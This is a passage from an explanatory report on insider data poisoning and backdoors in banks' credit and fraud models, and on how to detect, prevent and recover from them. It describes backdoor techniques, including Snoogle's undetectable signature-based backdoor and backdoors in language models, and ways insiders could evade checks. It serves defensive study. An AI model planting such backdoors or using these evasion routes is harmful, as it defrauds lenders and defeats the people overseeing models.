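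The governor hired Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. Daly and Allen (2024), in *Report of Independent Investigation of Connecticut State Police*, criticised the force for failing to respond effectively to the falsification it had discovered in 2018 and to follow up signs of wider problems. But they judged that 74 of the 81 flagged officers still in service had probably not engaged in intentional misconduct, and they referred the other seven to internal affairs. They attributed most discrepancies to carelessness and technical faults, such as dispatchers' mistakes and failures of in-car terminals and ticket printers. They found no evidence that any officer had meant to distort the racial figures.

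By this account, about eleven in twelve flagged officers still in service had made mistakes or had bad equipment. But the inquiry had its own weakness, because it relied on the state police to check each of the flagged officers' tickets. The police looked for other records that could explain each mismatch, and "reconciled" an officer once the number of unexplained mismatches fell below the auditors' threshold, so a reconciled officer could still have some. The police reconciled 89 of the 130 officers, failed to reconcile 29 and were still reviewing 12 when the inquiry ended. Daly and Allen interviewed ten of the officers whose discrepancies the police considered unintentional, and concluded that the police had done the work in good faith.

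Critics objected that the force had in effect investigated itself. Retired troopers did not have to cooperate with the inquiry, and only three spoke to it voluntarily. It reached no conclusion about 14 of the 49 retired officers, although retired officers made up six of the ten people with the most suspect records, including all of the top four. The five-year gap between the first discovery and the audit probably made intent harder to establish. Ken Barone, one of the auditors, stood by the audit and said police officials had begun to examine the data closely only about a month after its release.

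By June 2024 the state police had examined 16 officers, seven from the inquiry and nine from the force's own review, according to the Connecticut Department of Emergency Services and Public Protection's *Commissioner Higgins Provides Update on Investigation Into Racial Profiling Data* (2024). State prosecutors had already decided not to bring charges. In August the governor announced that federal officials had closed their investigation too, according to Connecticut Public's *Feds close investigation into CT state police ticketing scandal* (2024). CT Mirror reported that several officers still faced internal investigations and possible discipline.

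A bank that finds such mismatches can correct or exclude a record as soon as it knows the record is wrong, but accusing an employee requires evidence of intent, such as repeated changes that benefited the same person. Later comparisons are much easier when the same number appears in both systems, because an auditor can match each record exactly. The state police, for example, made electronic ticketing compulsory and began to store ticket numbers for all infractions.

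### Clustering just past a cut-off

Some checks don't need a second record for comparison. If staff adjust figures to get cases accepted, too many cases will fall just on the passing side of the cut-off, as they did when loan officers at the European bank kept requesting new ratings. An auditor can count the cases in a narrow band on each side. Suppose 400 applications fall within five points of a cut-off, with 260 above it and 140 below. If nobody were adjusting figures, and scores varied smoothly, about 200 would fall on each side, and chance would typically move that number by about ten. The excess of 60 is six times as large, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

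Honest behaviour can cause the same pattern. An adviser may tell a customer to borrow slightly less, or a customer may pay off a card to qualify. Moving the cut-off without announcing it helps, because staff who adjust figures until a case passes will produce a new cluster at the new cut-off, while customers who happen to have round-number incomes will stay where they were. The check also shows only that about 60 of the 260 cases in the example may have altered figures, and the auditor still has to find out which ones.

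### Comparing employees and suppliers

Suppose a bank randomly assigns 300 fraud alerts to each of ten investigators, who on average close 40 per cent as genuine transactions. Chance alone typically moves one investigator's rate by about 2.8 percentage points. An investigator who closes 55 per cent is more than five times that far from the average and deserves a closer look. But one who closes only 12 extra frauds as genuine would reach about 44 per cent, which is unremarkable. In the earlier example of a fraud detector that learned from investigators' verdicts, 12 false verdicts were enough to change the model.

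Unless cases are assigned at random, investigators with difficult cases will have unusual rates for good reasons. Large workforces also produce extreme rates by chance: among 1,000 investigators, about one honest person will be more than three standard deviations above the average. A better test is to have a second person recheck a random sample of each investigator's cases and count the disagreements, because this measures errors instead of unusual rates.

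A company can compare labelling suppliers in the same way, by sending the same 500 items to two of them. It should also keep the correct answers to some items secret and check those items itself when the finished file comes back, because the supplier runs its own checks too early to catch changes made through the upload account.

Thresholds like the one in Connecticut work best against people who falsify a lot. If the collections clerk handled 2,000 loans in a year, the 11 false labels would be about half a per cent of them, far below 20 per cent. Two or more clerks who split the false labels between them would be even harder to spot.

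### Grouping records by where they came from

Provenance is the record of where each data item came from and who changed it. An auditor can use it to sort records by employee, branch, supplier, upload or date of change and test each batch together. This helps RONI in particular, because a batch can have a measurable effect when a single record does not. If the bank removes the clerk's 11 edited records from the group of 200, the default rate becomes 19 in 189, or just over 10 per cent, and the bank goes back to refusing these borrowers. If it removes 11 records at random, the rate will usually stay near 9.5 per cent. If a handful of edits by one employee reverse the decision for a whole group of borrowers, they are worth investigating, even if each edit looks ordinary.

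Provenance also makes the flags more reliable in the example of 100,000 records. Suppose the bank knows staff changed 1,000 labels by hand after first recording them, and 90 of the 100 altered records are among these. Run on only these 1,000 records, with the same rates as before, the detection program would catch 81 of the 90 and wrongly flag about 18 of the 910 honest corrections. About 82 per cent of its 99 flags would then be real, compared with 4.3 per cent before, and checking them would take about two days instead of nine weeks. The bank would miss 19 altered records instead of 10.

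Searching only labels that were changed will miss those that were false from the start, as when a bribed investigator closes an alert. Grouping labels by employee can still help, but it will point to the wrong person if the attacker used a colleague's stolen login.

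## Testing the trained model for poisoning

False records can pass every check on the data and still change decisions, so a bank can also test the trained model for damage. Overall accuracy on cases held back from training is a poor test for this. The collections clerk who relabelled 11 loans got a bank to accept a group that makes up 0.2 per cent of its borrowers and has a 15 per cent default rate. A test set of 10,000 past loans contains about 20 such borrowers. The clean model refuses all 20 and is wrong about the 17 who repaid. The poisoned model accepts all 20 and is wrong about the three who defaulted. The poisoning therefore raises accuracy by 0.14 percentage points, although the bank had decided not to lend to groups this risky.

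A backdoor is even less visible, because ordinary test cases don't contain the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues submitted five poisoned datasets to Google's automated training service. The backdoors worked in at least about 97 per cent of triggered cases. Accuracy on clean cases never fell by more than about 0.3 points, and the service gave no warning.

### Results for small groups

A bank can instead compare predicted and actual outcomes for each group on a trusted holdout. In the clerk's group, the poisoned model predicts a default rate of 9.5 per cent, but the true rate is 15 per cent. Among 20 verified cases, the model would predict about two defaults and about three would occur, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among 200 cases, it would predict 19 and about 30 would occur, a gap that chance would rarely produce. A random holdout would need 100,000 verified loans to include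 about 200 from this group, so the bank should oversample small groups. Checking 500 groups this way would still raise about two false alarms by chance.

*Proposals for model vulnerability and security*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, points out that many banks already compare outcomes across groups to comply with fair-lending rules. Those groups usually follow legal categories such as race and sex, but an attacker might choose people with a certain job in a certain city. The essay also suggests scoring the institution's employees and contractors and looking for unusually favourable results. This check takes almost no work, but it misses an insider who poisons the data for a friend or a paying customer.

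An insider who controls the holdout can relabel 11 of the 30 defaults there too, and the prediction will then match the records exactly. If the bank takes its holdout from the poisoned store after the clerk's edits, this extra step is unnecessary. Someone outside the lending team should therefore check the holdout's labels against payments received and keep the only editable copy. Even a correctly labeled holdout reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger.

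### Comparison with another model

A bank can compare two models before releasing a new version because the comparison doesn't require loan outcomes. It scores the same 10,000 recent applications with the new model and an older one, then lists the cases, say 300, where the decisions differ. Retraining on clean data usually spreads the changes over many kinds of borrower, so a group in which all 20 applicants moved from refused to accepted is worth investigating.

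O'Reilly's essay recommends running the older, trusted model alongside the live one. When their predictions differ too much, the bank uses the trusted model's answer or sends the case to a person, and records the incident. The bank then has to maintain two systems. The trusted model also loses accuracy as the economy changes, so more and more of the disagreements will have causes other than poisoning.

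Comparing the current model with an older one helps only if the older one predates the poisoning. If an insider alters a few labels before each retraining, each version will look much like the one before it, so the bank should also compare the current model with one several years old. A second team that trains its own model on the same data store will reproduce the false labels. An insider can also replace the archived model or leave the affected group out of the comparison file. Comparing the models on all of last month's applications makes it harder to leave a group out.

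### Leaving out one source at a time

To trace a suspicious change to its source, the bank can retrain the model without the data from one branch, employee or supplier and see which decisions change. Suppose the clerk handled 80 of the 200 loans in the affected group. The other 120 include 18 defaults, or 15 per cent, and the model retrained without the clerk's loans refuses the group again.

A bank with 40 branches would need 40 extra rounds of training, which takes little computation for a scorecard but a lot for a large neural network. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (2025) describes a way to add or delete records in a trained tree model without retraining it from scratch. In the paper's test, adding backdoored records gave the trigger a 100 per cent success rate, and deleting those records removed the backdoor.

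Removing honest data also changes decisions, especially for groups near the cut-off, and removing the only branch in a region leaves the model with little information about customers there. The test therefore only identifies suspects, and someone still has to examine the records. It can miss two clerks who poison the same group, because leaving out either one leaves the other's false labels in place. An insider can also evade the test by using a colleague's login or by keeping the affected group out of the cases the bank uses to compare decisions.

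### Cases chosen at random

These tests all depend on recorded outcomes or on other models. A bank can get new evidence by investigating some cases, or approving some applicants, regardless of their scores. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), an imaginary tax authority audits only the returns its model flags. A supplier who had planted a backdoor in the model could sell tax evaders a way to avoid being flagged, and their returns would not be audited. If the authority also audited randomly chosen returns, the evaders would face a risk of audit that the supplier could not remove.

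Random checks work best against repeated schemes. In the earlier example, auditing 1 per cent of unflagged payments gave a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one of 30 hidden frauds. If 30 more get past the model every month, the chance of finding at least one over a year is about 97 per cent. But at the card company that Dal Pozzolo's team studied, 1 per cent of a day's payments would be about 1,800, far more than the 100 cards a day that the team assumed investigators could check. If the company used ten of those checks on random payments, it would have a 0.17 per cent chance of finding any of 30 frauds hidden that day. Random checks therefore suit loans and large insurance claims much better than card payments.

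Random approval is the only one of these tests that shows how refused applicants would have behaved. Suppose a lender gives €2,000 each to 500 people its model refused. If 100 default at a loss of €1,500 each and the other 400 bring in €150 each, the experiment costs €90,000. Suppose also that 50 of the 500 belong to a group for which a poisoned model predicts a 30 per cent default rate, when the true rate is 8 per cent. The lender would expect 15 defaults in that group and see about four. But if the poison had raised the prediction only from 8 to 10 per cent, just enough to get the group refused, the lender would expect five defaults and see about four, a difference too small to reveal the poisoning.

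An insider can defeat these checks by choosing the cases or by writing the verdicts. One team should select the random cases, and another should investigate them without seeing the model's scores. A dishonest investigator who saw the scores could recognise the random cases by their low scores and close them as genuine.

### Looking inside a neural network

Other methods look for backdoors in a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a record. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry explain why this can work when the raw records look normal. A trigger is a strong clue to the label, so training tends to make the network amplify it. Their method takes the activations for all the training records with one label, subtracts their average, and finds the direction in which they vary most. Each record's score is the square of its distance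 along that direction, and the defender removes the records with the highest scores.

Activation clustering, introduced in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), reduces the model's activations on its training records to fewer dimensions, then splits the records with each label into two clusters. To judge a suspicious cluster, the defender can train a new model without it and use that model to classify its records. The records are probably honest if the new model mostly gives them their recorded label, and probably poisoned if it mostly gives them some other label.

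Results on images vary widely. Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested both methods, separately and combined. On chest X-rays, the combination separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly. In the test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 10 per cent of the training images were poisoned and the backdoor worked 97.2 per cent of the time. The spectral scores were barely better than chance at detecting the poisoned images, and the clustering method flagged none.

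Tamang had set the program to ignore any cluster larger than 35 per cent of its class, because the method also splits clean classes in two. When 5,000 poisoned images were added to a class of 5,000, they made up half of the class, so the program ignored them. The clustering worked at lower poisoning rates, but on clean photographs it flagged 3 per cent or more of the images in two runs out of five. *PiDAn* (2022) reports worse results for both methods. Spectral signatures removed fewer than half of the poisoned images in one dataset and fewer than 30 per cent in another, and activation clustering at one setting flagged about half of the clean classes.

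The evidence on tables comes mainly from two studies. Pleiter and colleagues tried spectral signatures on TabNet, a neural network for tables. The method mostly separated poisoned records from clean ones, but largely failed once the attacker knew about it and chose more typical trigger values. Tajalli and colleagues told the defender the poisoning rate and used settings they thought least favourable to their own attack. Spectral signatures still failed in more than 75 per cent of cases, and poisoning was harder to detect at lower rates. Neural Cleanse and Beatrix, two other detectors, also missed the backdoor. Neither team tested activation clustering.

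Both teams also tried to remove backdoors by fine-pruning, which deletes neurons that clean records hardly activate and then trains the network further on clean data. On a dataset of forest types, Pleiter's team used 20,000 clean records to cut a backdoor's success rate from 99.7 to 4.2 per cent, and lost about three percentage points of accuracy. On card payments, Tajalli's team found that fine-pruning almost eliminated the backdoor in one network but left it working in 91 per cent of cases in another.

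These methods have two further limits in lending and fraud detection. First, XGBoost and random forests, which are common there, have no activations of this kind. O'Reilly's essay suggests counting how many cases reach each final branch of a tree as a rough equivalent. If a branch that held 0.1 per cent of the training data suddenly receives most of the new cases, someone may be exploiting it. Second, flipped labels may leave no internal trace. The clerk's 11 false records have the same features as the honest ones, so a network computes identical activations for both. Zeng and colleagues warn more generally that researchers still test many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of real financial conditions.

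### Voting by separately trained models

Another approach limits each record's influence without trying to find the false ones. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into parts, train one model on each and combine the models' predictions by vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only that record's contents, so changing one record cannot move any others to a different part.

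Suppose 250 models vote 160 to 90 to refuse a loan. In the version designed for label attacks, the formula ignores labels, so a changed label affects one model and can switch at most one vote. After 34 changes the vote is at worst 126 to 124 and the answer stands. A 35th could produce a tie, which the rule for ties might decide the other way. The general formula is

guaranteed changes = ⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

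where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. Here it gives (160 − 90 − 1) / 2 = 34.5, or 34.

If the attacker can also change features, altering a record counts as deleting one and adding another, which may affect two models. The same vote then withstands 17 altered records, or 34 added or deleted ones. An insider who controls the test data can't weaken the guarantee, because it doesn't use any. It holds only if the attacker cannot change the code that divides the data, trains the models or counts the votes.

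The cost is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10 show how much this matters.

| Attack covered | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes that at least half of the images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change to records | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Any change to records | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Any change to records | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, since under half are right to begin with |
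| Label changes only | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Label changes only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Label changes only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

Accuracy holds up much better when only the labels are in doubt, because all the models can first learn general patterns from all the images, ignoring their labels. This applies to a bank that distrusts only the labels its collections clerks record, but not to one whose loan officers falsify customers' debts, which are features.

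Levine and Feizi tested their method only on images, and it would be harder to use in lending because defaults are rare. If a bank divided 100,000 loans, including 3,000 defaults, among 250 models, each would have 400 loans and only 12 defaults among them, far below the 1,000 bad accounts that the FDIC describes as a normal minimum. The guarantee is also weakest for borderline applicants. A vote of 130 to 120 may withstand only four changed labels, and attackers prefer groups near the cut-off because their decisions are easy to change.

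The guarantee also covers backdoors planted through training data, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), if the trigger would not work on an unpoisoned model. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each record in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a model needs at least n records to get a case right, no method can withstand much more than N/n poisoned records in a dataset of N. If so, voting of this kind is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

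### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious trainer can do more than someone who only alters data. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company called "Snoogle" to train its loan classifier. The bank tests the classifier on held-out cases and finds it accurate. But Snoogle has planted a backdoor that gets any application approved after a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, and it secretly sells this service to applicants. Random checks miss the backdoor because applications with the required change almost never occur naturally.

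They prove two main results, which differ in how closely the bank can inspect the model. In the first, the bank can only submit cases and see the answers. The backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model changes its answer only when an application contains a valid signature. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can find even one application on which the altered and original models differ. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption most cryptography relies on. A bank that opened the model file might notice the added signature check.

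The second result holds even if the bank has the whole model and its training data, but only for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and changes only those numbers, so that they hide a key. Distinguishing the altered numbers from ordinary random ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that much post-quantum cryptography relies on. The backdoor's practical weakness is that the same secret change activates it in any application, so anyone who sees one application before and after the change can copy it.

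The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company followed the procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues note that this works when the company only provides computing power, but is much harder when the bank also depends on its expertise. They also show how to build a network that further training leaves unchanged, so the bank can't rely on training the model further.

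*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends undetectable backdoors to more kinds of model by scrambling the models' code, but *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes that approach as far too inefficient for practical use. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the random-number version with ordinary scientific software and found no detectable difference from clean models, though they did not reproduce the proof that detection is hard.

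### Replies from the defenders' side

One defense removes a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues do this by never relying on the model's answer to the suspicious input itself. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a few secret inputs. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program to add 27 and 23 instead, which gives the same total. The random shift makes it unlikely that the program receives a secret input, and repeating the process with new random numbers makes an error even less likely.

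The method works only if the true outcomes follow a suitable pattern, such as one close to a linear formula or a shallow decision tree, and nobody has shown that loan defaults do. A bank whose data were that simple could probably train its own scorecard, and the researchers say their method is useful only when it takes fewer resources than learning from scratch.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted through data alone would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a version of this for backdoors that enter training only through labels. If training can learn the secret rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many such examples can learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use labels to plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

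Kaneko tested this on four language models with sequences of 16 numbers. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models applied it correctly in 86 to 94 per cent of cases and the defender's in 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither side's models did better than guessing.

The proof does not cover a supplier who edits the model itself, or poisoned records whose features the attacker has tailored to a secret key. It also assumes the defender already has correctly labelled examples with and without the trigger. Kaneko tried generating such examples from the poisoned model with an existing search tool. For triggers that required several phrases at once, this worked with up to eight phrases but mostly failed with ten. A bank would usually have no known examples until an investigator traced several bad decisions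 to the same cause.

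## Access controls, legal duties and recovery

The collections clerk who relabelled 11 loans could get past most tests of the data and the model. A bank can also use controls that make such changes hard to carry out alone and easy to trace afterwards. Banks developed many of these controls to protect money, and the same controls can protect the records used to train models.

### Requiring a second person

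Different people should record an outcome, approve any change to it and assemble the training set, so that a dishonest clerk needs an accomplice. The bribed Amazon employees who allegedly approved their own appeals did not need one. Separating these jobs gives less protection when managers put the same pressure on everyone, as the State Farm adjusters alleged.

The second person also has to check the change itself, which Two Sigma's engineers did not do. When a clerk asks to change "defaulted" to "repaid", the approver can look for the money in accounts that the clerk cannot edit. Suppose a bank makes 150 honest corrections of this kind in a year and the clerk adds 11 false ones. Checking all 161 at ten minutes each takes about 27 hours. If the approver checks only a random tenth, there is about a 30 per cent chance of missing all 11 false ones.

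### Records that keep their own history

The most detailed official advice on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends an append-only ledger, a record that people can add entries to but cannot erase entries from. A corrected value becomes a new entry and the old one stays. The organisation digitally signs the original data, and anyone who later changes an item signs the change.

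The training job then checks the database's certificate before it reads anything. The agencies advise the organisation to abort training and audit the whole database if the check fails. They also recommend hashes, short codes that software computes from a file. Changing a single label produces a different code, so a bank that stores the code separately can tell whether its file has changed.

At the European bank where loan officers retyped customers' debts, this kind of ledger would have kept the earlier figures that the official systems deleted.

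A signature proves only that nobody has altered an entry since it was signed. If a bribed investigator marks a fraudulent transaction as genuine, the false verdict enters the ledger with a valid signature. The ledger still records who wrote it and when, which the bank needs to trace the damage later. A thief with a stolen login would leave the wrong name, but if the signing key is on a separate device, the thief would have to steal that too.

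The people who run a database can often edit its logs too, so the system should copy each entry immediately to storage that another team controls. The log must also cover every route to the data. Microsoft's exposed storage account, for example, could be changed through a link that its cloud service kept no record of.

### Hidden test items and call-backs

A client that itself checks hidden items with known answers will catch large changes more reliably than small ones. If a batch of 1,000 contains 50 such items and honest labellers get 4 per cent of cases wrong, the client would expect about two errors among the 50. If someone with the supplier's upload account changed 100 labels at random, the client would expect about seven, which should prompt questions. Only 11 random changes would miss the test items more often than not. The client can improve its chances of catching changes by placing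 more test items where a false label would be most profitable, such as claims from garages that send in many repair bills.

Call-backs protect against impostors. With a call-back rule, the help-desk agent in the Clorox case would have hung up and phoned the employee on the number in the staff directory. The same rule suits urgent requests to edit labels, replace a supplier's file or point a retraining job at a different table. It fails if the attacker has taken over the employee's phone number, or has bribed the employee to confirm the request.

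### Moving loan officers every three years

The effect of most of these controls on poisoning is unmeasured, but researchers have studied job rotation closely in lending. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) examined a large multinational bank's lending to small and medium-sized companies in Argentina, using data on 1,248 companies and 100 loan officers from December 1997 to December 2004. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and rated its risk every month from 1 (lowest) to 5. Officers therefore reported on the results of their own lending.

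The bank's policy recommended that no officer handle the same company for more than three years. An officer could anticipate a likely reassignment, and its date depended on when the relationship began, not on how the company was doing. The researchers compared the officers' ratings with those other banks gave the same companies in a public credit register.

During the first two years of a relationship, officers' ratings became more optimistic and worse at predicting default. After allowing for the other banks' ratings, companies rated 2 were no more likely to default than companies rated 1 at the end of the second year, but 28 percentage points more likely at the end of the third, when reassignment was close.

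The threat of reassignment seems to have caused this change, which also appeared where the officer ended up keeping the company. A second rating, which a computer calculated from financial statements and repayment history, showed no such pattern. In the *Journal of Finance* version, *Information and incentives inside the firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2010) again conclude that officers reported more accurately, and reported more bad news, when they expected to be replaced.

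Officers' career incentives help to explain why. According to the 2008 draft, an officer who downgraded a company in the third year went on to manage 15 per cent fewer companies. If the successor exposed the problem instead, the harm to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. New officers lost nothing by reporting bad news in their first six months. Rotation had no effect on the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

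If a bank trains a model on such ratings, the same rating can therefore carry different information depending on when the officer gave it. The evidence applies less directly to deliberate poisoning. The Argentine officers were protecting their reputations, and their successors would examine the same companies anyway. A successor to the collections clerk would have no reason to reopen 11 loans marked "repaid", so rotation would help in that case only if the new clerk had to recheck a sample of the old clerk's files.

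### What rotation costs

Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, found the opposite effect at a state-owned bank in India that also moved officers after about three years. They studied 12-month crop loans to farmers who kept no accounts and paid no taxes. Farmers repaid each loan in full at the end of its term, so a loan made late in an officer's posting came due under the successor.

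Loans made in the last six months of an officer's expected posting were 10 per cent more likely to default than earlier ones, rising to 18 per cent for the last three months and 22 per cent for the last month. Bhowal and colleagues attribute this mainly to officers taking less care over borrowers they would not have to collect from. Loans that should have passed to a successor but never did also performed worse, which suggests the handover was not the only cause. The researchers suspect incoming officers also made less effort, because managers could not tell which officer was to blame for a default.

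The difference between the two banks probably comes from how much a successor could check. The Argentine officers had financial statements and interim payments. The Indian officers relied mostly on their own impressions, apart from the record of whether a farmer had defaulted before. Near the end of a posting, they became less likely to lend to previous defaulters, so rotation did discipline them where a successor could check the record.

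Separating loan officers from their clients can itself do harm. Drexler and Schoar (2011), in *Does Soft Information Matters?*, report that existing clients became 15 per cent more likely to miss a payment when their loan officer was unexpectedly absent. Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover weakens the information a bank produces and raises its risk, though their study concerns staff leaving a bank, not being moved within it.

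Rotation therefore looks most useful for staff whose decisions leave a file that the next person can check, such as insurance adjusters with photographs and invoices. Changing the rotation dates without notice might also help. Among the Indian loans that passed from one officer to another, those from officers who completed their term defaulted more than those from officers whom the bank moved early. Bhowal and colleagues call this evidence suggestive at best, because they did not know why the bank moved those officers.

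### What the law requires

The main rules and guidance differ in legal force and in how they treat insiders.

| Text | Status | Date | Insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Binding | Credit scoring from 2 December 2027 | Not named |
| DORA, the EU's financial resilience law, and its technical standard | Binding on financial firms | In force since 17 January 2025 | Reached through separation of duties and safeguards against data misuse |
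| US guidance on model risk | Advice | 17 April 2026 | Not named |
| Joint guidance on AI data security | Advice | May 2025 | Named as a threat |
| FINOS entry on data poisoning | Voluntary industry framework | Not tied to a date | Not named |

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those that judge individuals' creditworthiness. Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the creditworthiness category, so a bank's credit-scoring model and its payment monitor can fall under different rules.

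Article 10 of the EU AI Act covers data governance. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in 2026, firms must manage where data comes from and how they label, clean and update it. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". A falsified label is an error whatever the motive, but the article contains no rule on tampering or staff access.

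The European Commission's *Article 15* names data poisoning and requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on the training data. However, the paragraph opens by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that fits an intruder far better than an investigator who closes alerts with a valid login. A lender that read it narrowly could leave the people with the easiest access out of its controls, although the sentence on poisoning doesn't limit who the attacker is. The article also requires measures against feedback loops in systems that keep learning, which is relevant to a fraud detector that learns from payments it has already passed.

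Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act do not apply to credit scoring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date for credit and other stand-alone high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, as the law firm Cooley explains. Under the amending text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, a high-risk system already in use on that date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The provision does not mention retraining. A lender could argue that refitting the same scorecard on newer loans leaves its design unchanged, in which case a model retrained every year might stay outside both articles.

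Financial firms in the EU have binding duties under DORA, the Digital Operational Resilience Act. Its technical standard on managing computer risks has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Bauer Group's *RTS (EU) 2024/1774*. Article 2 requires security policies that guard against intrusions and data misuse and preserve data authenticity and integrity (Springlex, *Article 2 General elements of ICT security policies, procedures, protocols, and tools*, 2024). A recital, part of the explanatory text before the articles, adds that firms should separate duties when they assign technology roles, to limit conflicts of interest.

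Smaller firms covered by DORA's simplified rules must record all changes to their computer systems, according to Advisera's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation*. Changing the code that calculates a feature would clearly count. But a clerk who changes a loan's label is using the system as intended, so a firm could follow its change procedure perfectly and never review the label.

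### What supervisors and industry bodies advise

In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other bank regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law.

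Several parts of the guidance would help against poisoning if a bank applied them with an attacker in mind. Under the guidance, banks should have independent experts with enough standing to force changes, check the quality of their data, and compare a model's predictions with real outcomes. They should also apply the same principles to data and models they buy. But the guidance treats bad data as a source of error and never mentions poisoning or dishonest staff, who could also alter the recorded outcomes used to check the model.

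The guidance covers conventional scorecards and fraud models but not generative AI, so it does not apply to a language model that writes labels or summarises claims. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators said they planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative ones. The 2026 overhaul also withdrew a 1997 bulletin for examiners on credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

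The joint guidance on AI data security comes closest to addressing the insider threat. It tells organisations to protect data against both insiders and network attacks from the moment they receive it. The guidance is only advice, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) "encouraged" government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it.

The agencies advise adding honest data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are only a few, but the experiments on language models described earlier suggest that this may not help and can even strengthen a backdoor. The agencies also write that gradual changes in a model's performance usually mean ordinary drift, while sudden ones suggest an attack. But an insider who altered a few labels before each retraining would also cause gradual change, as would the simulated thieves at the Italian bank who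 raised their transfers step by step.

FINOS warns that poisoned credit models can discriminate illegally, and that the damage may stay hidden until a major failure. Its entry does not mention employees, although they are best placed to make the label changes it describes.

### Stopping the damage and finding its source

When a bank suspects poisoning, correcting the false records at once would destroy evidence. Someone outside the affected team should first copy the training data, every stored version of the labels, the live model, the retraining settings and the logs. The bank should also suspend automatic retraining. Otherwise, a card company that retrains daily could replace the poisoned model before anyone has examined it, and train the new one on more false labels. Jian Wu of Two Sigma allegedly made further changes to hide earlier ones, which is a good reason to cut off a suspect's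 access before questioning them. During the investigation, the bank can use an older model or send borderline cases to staff.

An investigator can work back from a bad decision to the poisoned records behind it. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) automated this for neural networks. The program starts with a case that the poisoned model got wrong. It groups the training records by their effect on the model's parameters and discards the groups that did not contribute to the mistake, until only suspected records remain. In tests on images and malware with six kinds of attack, at least 98.4 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned records.

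Those results come from neural networks trained on carefully designed poison. Such tracing could not single out the clerk's 11 loans, which affect the model exactly as honestly recorded loans do. The bank would need the ledger, which would show 11 reversals by one person and no matching payments.

Once the bank knows who made the changes and when they began, it can restore a version of the data from before that date, but it then loses everything honest staff recorded afterwards. If the clerk started 18 months ago, the bank loses 18 months of outcomes and ends up with an out-of-date model. With an append-only ledger, it can instead replay every entry except those from the suspect login. If an outsider had stolen the login, this would also leave out the owner's honest entries, which the bank would have to check by hand.

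### Removing what the model learned

The bank can retrain a scorecard or a tree model on the repaired data. Retraining a large neural network takes much more computation, so researchers have looked for ways to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model, which they call machine unlearning.

In *Machine Unlearning*, Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) split the training data among several models in advance, as the voting defence does, so that deleting a record means retraining only the model that saw it. In their tests, retraining this way was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of shopping records and 2.45 times as fast on pictures of house numbers.

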